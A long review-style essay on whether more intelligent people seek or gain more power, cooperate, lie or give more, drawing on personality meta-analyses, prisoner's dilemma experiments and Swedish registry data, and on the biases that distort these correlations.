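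Mayoral and colleagues suggest that this is because people lose prestige once a group discovers that they know less than they claim, while coercion still works. They add that most evidence on the two routes comes from short-lived laboratory groups. Their own workplace study of supervisors and subordinates linked overconfidence, through coercive behavior, to better prospects of advancement, but it measured those prospects by what supervisors expected, not by who was later promoted.

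### Selfish and combative people at work

Following people over a whole career gives a better idea of whether coercion helps them gain power. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, contacted former students of several American universities who had completed personality questionnaires about 14 years earlier. They examined whether disagreeable students, those who were more quarrelsome, callous and deceitful, had gained more power.

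In the first study, 457 people reported their influence over decisions, their control over subordinates and their rank. Disagreeableness had practically no relation to later power, with a standardized effect of .05, compared with .25 for extraversion. A second study of 214 other people added ratings from 540 coworkers, and the effects were almost the same, at .02 for disagreeableness and .24 for extraversion. Disagreeable people did no better in organizations with a combative culture, and moderately disagreeable people did no better than very nice or very nasty ones. The margins of error in either study allow for an effect of disagreeableness of up to about .15, but not a large one.

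The coworkers' ratings suggest why disagreeable people gained no advantage. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which was associated with having less. Anderson and colleagues estimated the first effect at +.114 and the second at −.156, so they nearly cancel out.

Each of these estimates is the product of two steps. Disagreeableness correlated .22 with aggressive behavior, so the first effect of .114 implies that aggression had an effect of about .5 on power among equally helpful people. The plain correlation between aggression and power was only .21 because aggressive people tended to be less helpful, which reduced their power. Few people managed to both intimidate rivals and keep allies, but anyone who did would have had a considerable advantage.

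This explanation is less certain than the overall result. The researchers measured personality long before power, but measured aggression, helpfulness and power at the same time, so having power may make people more aggressive or more able to do favors. Participants also chose which coworkers to nominate, and probably avoided nominating their enemies.

Organizations promoted disagreeable people as often as agreeable ones, although Anderson and colleagues cite evidence that disagreeable people do a lot of damage once in charge.

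In the first study, Anderson and colleagues also had college grades, a rough measure of ability, for 317 participants. Grades didn't predict power 14 years later. If anything, students with better grades had slightly less of it (−.10, with a margin of −.21 to .01). But grades reflect diligence as well as intelligence, and they correlated only .27 with scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test. The universities had also selected these students partly for ability, so the result is weak evidence against the positive correlation that Judge and colleagues found.

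### Why the smartest people rarely rule

The smartest people usually aren't the ones in charge. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, among others, has used a similar observation to argue that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. But the smartest people usually wouldn't be in charge even if intelligence helped people gain power and everyone wanted it equally.

If 1,000 people competed for one position and intelligence correlated .27 with whatever decided the contest, the most intelligent person would have about a 1% chance of winning, ten times the chance in a random draw. The winner's expected IQ would be about 113, and roughly 190 of the competitors would have a higher IQ than that. A country could therefore have unremarkable rulers for generations even if its most intelligent citizens were no less ambitious than everyone else.

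Rank also depends on what other people do. Cheng's *Dominance, prestige, and leveling* describes how, in many small-scale societies, so-called Big Man leaders can't force anyone to obey and keep their influence only as long as their skills benefit their followers. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that strong alliances are important to power in all areas of life. Anderson's study doesn't cover electoral politics, but Anderson thinks disagreeable politicians may have trouble keeping the allies they need.

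Institutions limit what a clever person can do alone. Elections favor popular candidates, hereditary titles pass by birth, and promotion by seniority depends on length of service. A brilliant and ruthless official still has to get past auditors, courts and colleagues who together know far more than any one person. If that official never rises, we can't tell whether they lacked ambition or faced too much opposition.

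The human evidence is an even poorer guide to what much greater ability could achieve. In Simonton's model, very intelligent leaders lose influence because others can't follow them. The model assumes that they can't simplify their message without sounding condescending to some people and unsophisticated to others. Antonakis and colleagues point out that if leaders could do so, their influence would keep rising with intelligence, though by ever smaller amounts. Someone far more capable than any human might also need fewer allies, or win them more easily. We can't tell from studies of managers and students, most of whom are within two or three standard deviations of each other.

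## Intelligence, cooperation and honesty

How people treat others depends partly on what they gain by it. A shopkeeper who sees the same customers every week has good reason to give correct change even if he doesn't care about them. To find out whether more intelligent people treat others better, we have to compare situations in which people gain from treating others well with situations in which they don't.

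### When cooperation pays

Economists often study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. These are the points they earn in a version that several recent experiments share:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 48 each | Player 12, partner 50 |
| **Player defects** | Player 50, partner 12 | 25 each |

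In a single round, defecting earns a player 50 instead of 48 if the partner cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the partner defects. But if both players reason this way, each gets 25, when each could have had 48 if both had cooperated.

Repeating the game changes the calculation, because a partner can retaliate. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. The expected totals are

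$$\text{always cooperate} = \frac{48}{1-\delta} \qquad\qquad \text{always defect} = 50 + \frac{25\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Cooperating earns more than defecting if δ is above .08, because a defector gains 2 points at once but loses 23 in every later round. At δ = .75, which gives an average of four rounds, cooperating earns a total of 192 points and defecting earns 125. An impatient player gives later rounds little weight, which has the same effect as a lower δ, and may defect for the 2 points.

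Some partners defect from the start. A player who opens with cooperation against one of them and then always defects scores 13 points less than a player who defects throughout. Finding a partner who is willing to cooperate gains 67 points, so cooperation is worth trying if more than about 16% of partners are willing.

### Repeated games

Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities since 1959. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average SAT score. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because selective universities differ from others in many ways besides test scores, and Jones had only university averages, not the players' own scores.

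Studies that tested the players themselves had mixed results. In a 150-round game, Terhune (1974) found a nonsignificant correlation of only .10 between a pair's average score and how often both cooperated. Segal and Hershberger (1999) found a correlation of .31 in a 100-round game, but their players were twins who knew they were playing each other.

Experiments that sort people by intelligence give much clearer results. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students at the University of Warwick a test of abstract reasoning. Two days later, students with higher scores and students with lower scores played the game above in separate rooms, with δ = .75, against a series of randomly chosen partners for 45 minutes. The researchers didn't tell the students how the groups were formed, and of about 100 students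 they asked afterward, only one or two guessed.

The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often for the first five games. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring groups and stayed at around 40% in the low-scoring ones. This difference is far larger than the correlations between intelligence and personality would suggest. But it is a difference between groups, and groups can magnify small differences between people, because someone who meets many defectors soon has good reason to defect too.

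Proto and colleagues think the divergence began with errors. Students in the low-scoring groups more often defected immediately after a round in which both players had cooperated, which was not the best choice under any of the strategies the researchers identified. They compare this to "goal neglect", a failure to apply a rule that one knows. In an earlier experiment on goal neglect, people read out letters from one side of a screen until a minus sign told them to switch sides. People with lower scores more often ignored the sign, although they could state the rule when asked.

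Small error rates matter because either player can make the mistake. In a four-round game that begins with mutual cooperation, each player has three chances to spoil it. If both players err 2% of the time, about 89% of pairs finish without a mistake, compared with 53% if both err 10% of the time.

Two further games support this explanation. In a stag hunt, both players earn the most by cooperating, and neither can gain by defecting on a cooperative partner. High-scoring and low-scoring groups both learned to cooperate quickly and kept doing so. In a game where players could gain a few points by abandoning a fair compromise, the low-scoring groups did worse, as they had in the prisoner's dilemma. The groups thus differed only when players could gain by abandoning cooperation. If high scorers simply understood the rules better, they should have done better in the stag hunt too.

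Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, repeated the experiment with 214 people in Heidelberg and added mixed groups. High-scoring groups again came close to full cooperation, while low-scoring groups took longer to cooperate and reached a lower level. During the first 20 games, people in the low-scoring groups cooperated about 22% less often than people in mixed groups and earned 5.6 points less per round.

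Low scorers learned to cooperate faster in mixed groups, but high scorers were less likely to cooperate again after a partner's defection there than when they played among themselves. In the researchers' model, forgiving strategies earn less and harsh ones spread as errors become more common in a group, which may explain the high scorers' behavior. Average earnings were still higher with mixed groups than with separate ones.

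### One-shot games

When two strangers play a single anonymous round of the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate, but roughly half of people do. Kanazawa and Fontaine, in *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found that more intelligent players were less likely to cooperate. They argue that human brains evolved in small groups, where truly anonymous encounters hardly existed, and that intelligence helps people grasp such an unfamiliar situation. The evolutionary part is speculative, and the result can be explained without it, since some players may not have realized that defecting had no downside for them.

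Other games, including the dictator game described earlier and the public goods game, measure generosity more directly. In the public goods game, members of a group decide how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) lists four studies of such games in which more intelligent people were less generous or cooperative, three in which they were more generous, and two that found no relation.

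Even this mixed list may be slightly too favorable. It includes a study by Guo and colleagues as a positive result from a game, but Tyshko (2020), in *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds*, describes it as research on everyday helping. Another positive result, from Millet and Dewitte, comes from an unusual public goods game. Participants first watched their group miss its target twice, raising 95% and then 98% of the money it needed. The people who then paid more than their share were more intelligent than the rest. But when a group is 2% short, paying a little extra may be the best way to get the benefit, so the choice could reflect good judgment as much as generosity.

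Those who paid exactly their share were, if anything, slightly less intelligent than those who paid less, although chance could explain that difference.

Trust games are more informative. One player can send money to another, the experimenter increases the amount, and the second player decides how much to return. Burks and colleagues (2009) ran such a game with trainee truck drivers. According to Proto and colleagues' summary, people with higher IQs sent more. When they moved second, they also returned more to partners who had sent a lot and less to partners who had sent little.

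People may send money out of self-interest because they expect the other person to reciprocate, but returning money after a single anonymous exchange earns nothing. The amounts that higher scorers returned therefore suggest that they cared more about fairness, although they were less generous to partners who had not trusted them.

Participants' mistakes can distort all these results. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis, concludes that people with lower scores appear to have different attitudes to risk only because they make more errors on badly balanced tests. The same could happen in a dictator game. Suppose everyone wants to give away £2 out of £10, but some choices are random and average £5. A group that chooses at random 10% of the time will give an average of £2.30, and a group that does so 30% of the time will give £2.90. The second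 group looks more generous, although everyone wants to give the same amount. Some of the negative results for intelligence may have arisen this way.

We also shouldn't expect large correlations. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of personality and behavior in six economic games, including all of those above. Across 51 traits, the average correlations with prosocial behavior (behavior that benefits others) ranged from −.18 to .26. If even traits chosen for their relevance to selfishness or kindness predict behavior this weakly, we will learn little about intelligence from a single game with a hundred players.

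### Generosity outside the laboratory

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes the Global Preference Survey, in which 80,000 people in 76 countries answered questions about altruism, trust, patience and other preferences. People with higher cognitive ability reported slightly more altruism, by about 0.04 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability. This relationship varied between countries.

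The survey asked people to rate their own skill at mathematics instead of testing their intelligence. This might explain why the figure is so low, but a Swedish comparison suggests it's only part of the reason. Among 581 Swedish men who had taken an intelligence test, Elinder and Erixson found a difference of 0.15 standard deviations in self-reported altruism. When they used the men's self-rated mathematics instead, the difference was still 0.11. The link may be stronger in Sweden than in the average country.

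Elinder and Erixson's main study uses test scores and records rather than self-reports. Nearly all Swedish men born between 1951 and 1979 took an intelligence test when they enlisted for military service. The researchers linked the scores of about 1.2 million of them to records of charitable gifts, voting in the 2009 European election and ownership of cars that run on cleaner fuels. They also compared twins within 5,890 pairs to account for upbringing and some genetic influence.

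The table shows how much more likely each behavior was with each standard deviation increase in intelligence. The correlations are approximate conversions from the study's figures.

| Behavior | All men | Correlation | Between twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | .19 | 26% |
| Voting | 30% | .26 | 11% |
| Having a cleaner car | 14% | .05 | 13% |

The percentages sound more impressive than the correlations because they are relative. Only about 17% of the men had given to charity, so a 41% increase is about 7 percentage points. Still, intelligence correlates more strongly with giving and voting than with most personality traits.

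Comparing twins reduces the link with giving by about a third and the link with voting by more than half, so family background evidently accounts for much of both. *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the difference in car ownership between twins was no longer statistically significant in the published version of the study. Education explained part of the other links, but income did not.

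Charitable giving is the best measure of kindness among these three behaviors, though the tax records miss small and anonymous gifts. People also vote because they find politics interesting, and they may choose a cleaner car to save fuel or impress the neighbors. Elinder and Erixson acknowledge that less intelligent people may do as much or more for others in ways the study didn't cover, such as volunteering.

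Personality questionnaires show less of a difference. Stanek and Ones found that general intelligence correlates .09 with trust and .00 with cooperation. But these questionnaires measure how people describe their usual manner, and someone who is argumentative at work can still give to famine relief.

### Lying and crime

Experiments on lying usually make it impossible to catch any individual liar. In *Clever enough to tell the truth*, Ruffle and Tobol (2017) asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private and report the number. Each point earned the soldier half an hour's early release from the base. Honest reports should average 3.5, so the researchers could compare the averages of groups of soldiers with that figure.

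Soldiers with higher military entrance scores were more honest on average. These scores don't measure only intelligence, but Ruffle and Tobol found the same pattern with two measures of cognitive ability among 156 civilians who rolled a die for cash.

A clever liar might report a four or five because a six looks suspicious, which would make the more intelligent participants seem more honest than they were. But anyone who thought it through would have realized that a six was as likely as any other number, so reporting one didn't prove a lie. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligent people exploit others whenever they can do so safely.

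Lying does require some ability. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding and colleagues (2015) took three-year-olds who had never lied in a hiding game and taught them that other people can hold false beliefs. The children then began to lie to win the game. Nearly all adults already understand false beliefs, so differences in how often they lie probably depend more on willingness than on ability.

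Crime records show a stronger relation. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, linked the enlistment scores of about 700,000 Swedish men to convictions for violent crime. Men with higher scores had fewer convictions. The association fell from −.19 in the population to −.10 between full brothers, who share much of their upbringing and some of their genes, so roughly half of it remains after allowing for what brothers share. The researchers concluded that measurement error alone couldn't explain the drop.

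Some of this difference may appear only because clever offenders escape arrest more often, but the studies of undetected offenders described earlier disagree about whether they do.

### Concern, foresight and having more to lose

More intelligent people might behave better for at least three reasons. They may care more about others, perhaps because they understand other people's needs better. The philosopher Peter Singer has suggested that ethical reasoning is a by-product of high intelligence. They may also be better at anticipating when cheating a partner now will hurt them later. Or they may have more to lose, since a criminal conviction does more damage to a surgeon's career than to the prospects of someone already out of work.

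When nobody can retaliate and people have nothing to lose, only greater concern for others would make them behave better. Foresight would make no difference, or would make them behave worse by helping them notice that they can defect safely.

The Warwick experiments point clearly to foresight, and the consistency to act on it, as the reason for the difference between groups. Everyone played for the same points, so having more to lose can't explain it. If the reason were greater concern for others, the difference should have appeared in the first round. When Proto and colleagues sorted other students by agreeableness, a trait that includes altruism and trust, the more agreeable groups did begin by cooperating about 10% more, though most of that difference then faded. Groups sorted by intelligence began with similar rates of cooperation and diverged as they gained experience. High and low scorers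 were also equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice.

The researchers then lowered δ to .5, so that games lasted two rounds on average. Players can still gain by cooperating, but the possible gain from finding a willing partner falls from 67 points to 21. For cooperation to be worthwhile, a player now needs to believe that more than about 38% of partners are willing. Cooperation was low in both kinds of group, except in one high-scoring session, where it rose. Evidently, whether more intelligent players cooperated depended on how much they could gain from it.

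High scorers' beliefs about their partners also matter. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, let some players see their own test score and roughly how their partner had done. The higher scorer in a pair was about 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the first round than in games where nobody saw the scores. As a result, the lower scorers earned about 2.3 points less in that round, while the higher scorers' earnings hardly changed.

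In a second game, the players had to agree on one of two outcomes, each favoring a different player by 48 points to 25. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. Higher scorers who knew their partner had scored lower insisted on their preferred outcome more often. They didn't get it more often, but their partners got theirs less often. This behavior disappeared when the researchers cut the smaller payoff from 25 to 12. The researchers suspect that high scorers expected more resistance from a partner who stood to get so little.

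The idea that intelligent people behave better because they have more to lose explains the crime figures better than it explains the results of the games. Comparing brothers doesn't rule it out, because a brother with higher scores will often have a better job to protect. Foresight could also account for much of the link between intelligence and crime, since most violent crime does the offender more harm than good. We therefore can't infer from the crime figures how intelligent people would behave if crime benefited them and they were sure of getting away with it.

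The evidence that more intelligent people care more about others comes from situations where good behavior earned little or nothing: returning money in a trust game, reporting a low die roll and giving to charity. Guo and colleagues also attributed the link between intelligence and everyday helping to empathy and to the importance people placed on being moral. That evidence is correlational, and people who help a lot may come to think of themselves as moral. The Swedish data on giving are stronger. Richer people can afford to give more, but Elinder and Erixson found that allowing for income made little difference to the link with intelligence.

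Kanazawa and Fontaine's result counts against this, as do the other games in which more intelligent people gave less than others or no more. Together, the findings suggest that more intelligent people tend to care slightly more about others, at least in Sweden and similar countries. That difference is far too small to explain cooperation rates of 80% or 90% in one group and 40% in another. Most of that gap would probably disappear if cooperation no longer benefited the people cooperating.

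## What distorts the human correlations

Intelligence correlates at about .10 or less with dominance, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Several known biases are large enough to create a correlation of that size or hide a real one, and they shift the correlations in different directions.

### One dominant data set

Stanek and Ones found a corrected correlation of .26 between general intelligence and compassion, from 17 samples with 357,568 people. But 99% of those people came from a single sample, Project Talent. When Stanek and Ones removed it, the correlation fell to −.01, from 16 samples with 3,021 people. Readers could not have seen this dependence on one sample from the original credibility interval, which ran only from .24 to .28. Without Project Talent, the interval ran from −.18 to .17.

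Project Talent tested more than 440,000 students at 1,353 American high schools in 1960. The students took ability tests and marked how well 150 statements described them. Of these statements, 108 counted toward ten personality scales. Pozzebon, Damian and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the validity and reliability of the Project Talent Personality Inventory*, gave the same statements to 3,934 American adults.

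Exactly ten traits in Stanek and Ones's tables lose a sample of about 354,500 people when Project Talent is removed, and these traits match the ten scales well. The last column below shows the adults' average answer, from 1 ("not very well") to 5 ("extremely well"). Two traits are reversed so that they run in the same direction as the scales.

| Trait | Project Talent scale | Correlation with Project Talent | Correlation without it | Average answer |
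|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industriousness | Mature Personality | .32 | .13 | 3.9 |
| Even temper | Calmness | .29 | .08 | 3.9 |
| Compassion | Social Sensitivity | .26 | −.01 | 3.9 |
| Order | Tidiness | .17 | −.03 | 3.6 |
| Openness to art and experience | Culture | .22 | .03 | 3.5 |
| Self-esteem | Self-Confidence | .25 | .15 | 3.4 |
| Sociability | Sociability | .10 | −.01 | 3.2 |
| Activity | Vigor | .23 | .09 | 2.9 |
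| Dominance | Leadership | .11 | .10 | 2.7 |
| Lack of caution | Impulsiveness | .08 | −.03 | 2.5 |

In *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones tried to explain why Project Talent's results were so different. Too many students at the top or bottom of a scale would have weakened the correlations, but they found no sign of that. Other samples of American teenagers from the same period gave ordinary results. Their best guess is that diligent students may have tried hard on the ability tests, while less diligent ones saw no point because the results had no effect on their future. In *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, Kyllonen and Kell (2018) argue that personality affects scores on ability tests, that ability affects scores on personality tests, and that these influences are hard to separate.

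Effort explains the result for industriousness better than the one for compassion. But the two scales correlated .63 among the adults Pozzebon and colleagues studied. If they were as closely related in 1960, a correlation of .32 between intelligence and industriousness would by itself produce a correlation of about .20 between intelligence and compassion (.32 × .63).

Careless answering may also distort the correlations. The original researchers scored each answer as 1 or 0, and two of the five possible answers earned a 1. A student who answered at random would therefore score about 40% on every scale. If the typical student scored 70% for compassion and 25% for leadership, the careless student would look unusually callous and keen to lead. If weaker readers were careless more often, intelligence would correlate more positively with compassion than with leadership.

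The table fits this fairly well. The three scales with the highest average answers have the three highest correlations with intelligence. Leadership and impulsiveness have the lowest averages and two of the three lowest correlations. But the same pattern would appear if brighter students claimed more of the qualities that most people like to claim. The adults' answers are also just a rough guide to how teenagers answered half a century earlier.

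Whatever the reason, the .26 is not good evidence that intelligent people are more compassionate. The −.01 comes from few people, but two similar traits with more data also have correlations near zero (−.05 for tender-mindedness, from 6,753 people, and .02 for nurturance, from 11,264). The correlation between compassion and fluid ability is −.07. Dominance is the only one of the ten traits whose correlation barely depends on Project Talent.

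### Combining different groups

Correlations can also change when researchers combine data from groups that differ. For *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, Michels obtained raw data from seven studies of psychopathy, covering 966 people. Within most of the studies, psychopathy correlated about −.1 with IQ. In the combined data, the correlation was −.32 (confidence interval −.38 to −.26).

Michels suggests that range restriction may have made the separate correlations too small. A study of prisoners, for example, includes few people with low psychopathy scores. On this view, −.32 would be closer to the true correlation.

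Range restriction on psychopathy would have to be extreme to explain the whole difference. In the combined data, psychopathy scores had a standard deviation of 8.1 on the 40-point checklist. To shrink the correlation from −.32 to −.1, the standard deviation in the typical study would have to be only about 2.4, with nearly everyone within five points of the study's average.

The groups may instead have had different averages for other reasons. They included serious juvenile offenders, women in prison and civilly committed sexual offenders. If one group scores high on psychopathy and low on IQ, and the reverse is true of another, the combined data will show a negative correlation even if the two traits are unrelated within each group. Michels also had to convert scores from a short version of the checklist and from two intelligence tests to common scales, and a small error in a conversion would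 shift a whole group's scores.

Suppose that differences between group averages account for a share *B* of the variation in each trait. Then

$$r_{\text{combined}} = (1-B)\,r_{\text{within}} + B\,r_{\text{between}}$$

where *r*<sub>between</sub> is the correlation between the group averages. With −.1 inside the groups, *B* must be at least .25 to give −.32. If *B* is .40, the group averages need to correlate about −.66, which could easily happen by chance with only seven groups.

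The slopes within the seven studies could help decide between the explanations. In the combined data, each extra point on the checklist goes with an IQ about half a point lower. Choosing people by their psychopathy scores narrows the spread of those scores but leaves this slope unchanged. If the slopes within the studies are much flatter than that, range restriction on psychopathy can't be the main explanation.

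Michels considers the average from more than 100 studies more credible than the combined data, and cites earlier work in which correcting for range restriction made no real difference. That seems right, though the separate studies may still understate the correlation somewhat.

Combining different groups in one sample could also affect the correlation between intelligence and dominance. Suppose a company's managers average 0.7 standard deviations above its other employees in both traits, but the traits are unrelated within each group. A sample with equal numbers of managers and other employees would show a correlation of .11, the same as Stanek and Ones's average.

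### Selection into the sample

Selection can create a correlation between traits that are unrelated in the population. Suppose a university considers two unrelated traits, each normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It admits everyone whose scores add up to more than 1, about 24% of applicants. Anyone who gets in with a low score on one trait must have a high score on the other, so the two correlate negatively among students.

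The size of the correlation follows from the sum and the difference of the two scores, *X* and *Y*. Among all applicants, both have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 2. Admission cuts the variance of the sum to about .47, because only high sums remain, and leaves the variance of the difference at 2. The correlation among students is then

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X+Y)-\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(X+Y)+\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)} = \frac{.47-2}{.47+2} \approx -.62$$

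In real admissions, luck, money and other qualities also matter, so each trait correlates less with the decision. If a university still admits the top 24%, but each trait correlates only .5 with the score that decides admission, the two traits correlate −.24 among students. If each trait correlates .3 with the score, the correlation among students is only −.07. If only one of the traits matters, selection creates no correlation between them.

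Whether student samples mislead therefore depends on which traits help people get into university. Diligence and intelligence both raise grades, so the two should correlate more negatively among students than among people in general. Dominance probably has little effect on admission. If manipulative pupils have slightly worse school records, those who still get in will tend to be brighter, which could produce the slightly positive correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism among students.

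Selection on a trait also narrows its spread, so researchers can check for selection by looking at how much scores vary. *Personality and Intelligence Interact in the Prediction of Academic Achievement* describes pupils at German academic-track schools whose intelligence scores varied less than usual, while their personality scores varied about as much as other people's. These schools evidently select for intelligence but not much for personality, so their selection is unlikely to create large correlations between the two.

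Student samples can give odd results. Colom and Shih Ma (2024), in *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, found a correlation of −.24 between general ability and agreeableness among 299 Spanish university students, 83% of them women. Stanek and Ones's average for the same correlation is −.01, from 329,621 people. Selection by university admission alone probably can't explain the gap, because that would require agreeableness to help with admission about as much as ability does.

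Selection can also distort the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy among prisoners. If low intelligence and high psychopathy both make prison more likely, an intelligent prisoner will tend to be more psychopathic than an equally intelligent person outside, which pushes the correlation upward. Many of the psychopathy studies tested offenders, so the average correlation of about −.07 may be less negative than the correlation in the general population.

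Ordinary range restriction seems to matter less. *Of Anchors & Sails* cites estimates that occupational sorting reduces the spread of ability by about 10% and of personality by about 4%. Correcting for both would raise a correlation of .10 to only about .12. Restriction is more serious if the true relation is curved. Ackerman notes that if people with moderate levels of a trait are the most intelligent, a sample from the low end can show a positive correlation and a sample from the high end a negative one.

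### Self-report and faking

*Of Anchors & Sails* includes only self-reported personality, not ratings by other people or records of behavior. An intelligent manipulator might recognize what a questionnaire measures and give innocent answers. This would lower the measured correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism and could hide a positive one. The same concern arises when researchers test language models.

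Job applicants have a reason to make a good impression, and if cleverer applicants are better at it, intelligence should correlate more strongly with attractive traits in job selection than elsewhere. Schilling, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores*, tested this with 115 samples totaling 46,265 people. In selection situations, intelligence had a corrected correlation of .105 with agreeableness and .130 with conscientiousness, compared with .055 and .001 elsewhere.

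The selection figures combine real applicants with laboratory volunteers who imagined applying for a job or followed instructions to fake. The two groups differ considerably:

| Trait | No selection | Real applicants | Laboratory volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .06 | .08 | .16 |
| Conscientiousness | .00 | .08 | .25 |
| Emotional stability | .04 | .15 | .21 |
| Extraversion | .01 | .09 | .19 |
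| Openness to experience | .15 | .21 | .35 |

Schilling and colleagues suggest that laboratory instructions make everyone about equally keen to fake, so differences in skill show more clearly. Real applicants vary in how much they want to fake. For agreeableness, the trait in the table most opposed to Machiavellianism, real applicants hardly differ from non-applicants.

This comparison doesn't measure faking directly, but other studies come closer. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* used a statistical model to separate faking from personality in a high-stakes test. People who seemed to fake more tended to score higher on intelligence, mental speed and arithmetic, although the correlations were weak to moderate. *The "g" in Faking* (Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues, 2018) treated faking as a skill. Participants answered questionnaires as if applying for particular jobs, and the researchers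 compared their answers with an ideal profile based on experts' ratings, then related the results to cognitive ability.

The ability to fake also seems fairly general. *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever* found that people who were good at posing as ideal employees also tended to be good at feigning poor mental health, although the researchers urge caution about how well their tests captured a single ability. Someone who can do either can probably also hide a habit of manipulating people.

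Anonymous volunteers have less to gain from lying than applicants do. *Testing personality in student selection* cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which the same people described themselves moderately more favorably when the stakes were high. If clever volunteers hid their Machiavellianism as much as clever applicants seem to exaggerate their agreeableness, the true correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism would be about .02 higher than observed. If they behaved like the laboratory volunteers, it would be about .11 higher. Faking could therefore hide a weak link, but probably not a strong one.

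Other measures don't suggest that clever people are hiding bad character. If anything, interviewers' psychopathy ratings, the Israeli soldiers' die rolls and the Swedish records of giving and crime all link higher intelligence to better character.

Observers can disagree with self-reports about dominance too. In Prüfer's groups of students, intelligence was unrelated to how dominant people said they were, but group members were somewhat more likely to see intelligent members as leaders. They may have noticed who gave useful answers, but the self-reports still didn't capture some of the influence that intelligence gave people.

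### Education, income and opportunity

Intelligent people tend to stay in school longer and get jobs with more pay and authority. Running a department may then make them more dominant. Well-off parents may also give their children a better education and the confidence to speak up, which would make intelligence and dominance correlate even if neither affected the other.

Project Talent has problems, but its students had not yet started their careers, so success at work can't have caused the correlation between intelligence and dominance among them. The uncorrected correlation was about .09, against .08 in all the other samples. It could still have come from family background, or from teachers who put bright pupils in charge of things.

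Intelligence's links with giving, voting and violent crime shrank by roughly half in the Swedish comparisons of twins and brothers, which shows how much family background can matter. If family background accounted for a similar share of intelligence's link with dominance, that correlation would fall from .10 to about .05. This is only an analogy, since dominance may depend on upbringing more or less than voting does.

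Researchers can't solve the problem just by adjusting for education and income. If intelligence helps someone become a surgeon, and being a surgeon makes them more assertive, then intelligence has affected their assertiveness. Adjusting for occupation would remove that effect along with the bias. The adjusted correlation shows only whether more intelligent people are more dominant than others in the same position.

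### Age and sex

Combining men and women can distort a correlation only if their averages differ on both measures. In Pozzebon and colleagues' sample of adults, men scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on leadership, and women scored 0.42 higher on social sensitivity. Even if the sexes also differed by 0.1 standard deviations on an intelligence test, combining them in equal numbers would shift the correlation between intelligence and either measure by only about .01.

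Age can distort the correlations more. Adults in their 60s scored 0.71 standard deviations higher on self-confidence than those in their 20s. Older people usually do worse on reasoning tests unless the scores are adjusted for age. If their average were one standard deviation lower, confidence and reasoning would correlate about −.15 in a sample with equal numbers from the two age groups, even if they were unrelated among people of the same age. Leadership scores differed by only 0.01 standard deviations between the age groups, so age probably doesn't explain the correlation with dominance.

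Michels found no consistent effect of age, sex or country on the dark triad results, but the effects of such characteristics are hard to separate from those of others, such as the test used. Researchers use the psychopathy checklist mostly with offenders and questionnaires mostly with other people, so a difference in results could come from either the test or the people taking it.

### Western samples and unpublished studies

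Nearly all the samples in O'Boyle and colleagues' dark triad meta-analysis came from the United States and Canada, and Michels searched only for publications in English and German. We don't know whether this raises or lowers the average correlations. Intelligent people may have more reason to seek power in a country where success in examinations leads to high office than in one where family connections decide who gets ahead.

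Stanek and Ones made a much greater effort to avoid this problem. According to *Of Anchors & Sails*, they searched in English, German, Chinese and Spanish, and used databases covering Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. Their sample may still be unbalanced, because psychologists in rich countries have published far more. Where they found large differences between settings, as they did for ambition, an average may be a poor guide to a country that researchers have hardly studied.

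Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor striking results over dull ones, is probably a smaller problem. About 63% of Stanek and Ones's correlations came from unpublished sources. Most of the original researchers were studying something else, such as health or job performance, so they had little reason to hide a weak correlation between intelligence and personality. Michels also found no sign that studies with disappointing results were missing.

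### The extremes of ability

Samples contain very few exceptionally intelligent people. Only about one person in 740 has an IQ above 145, so a typical study of 200 people probably includes none. Without Project Talent, Stanek and Ones's estimate for dominance comes from 64,083 people. Fewer than 90 of them would have an IQ that high if they were representative of the general population.

An average correlation could therefore hide even a large change at the highest IQs. Suppose everyone with an IQ above 145 were a standard deviation more dominant than the overall trend predicts. The correlation for the whole population would rise only from .100 to .104. A sudden rise in ruthlessness or kindness among these people would be just as hard to see in the correlation.

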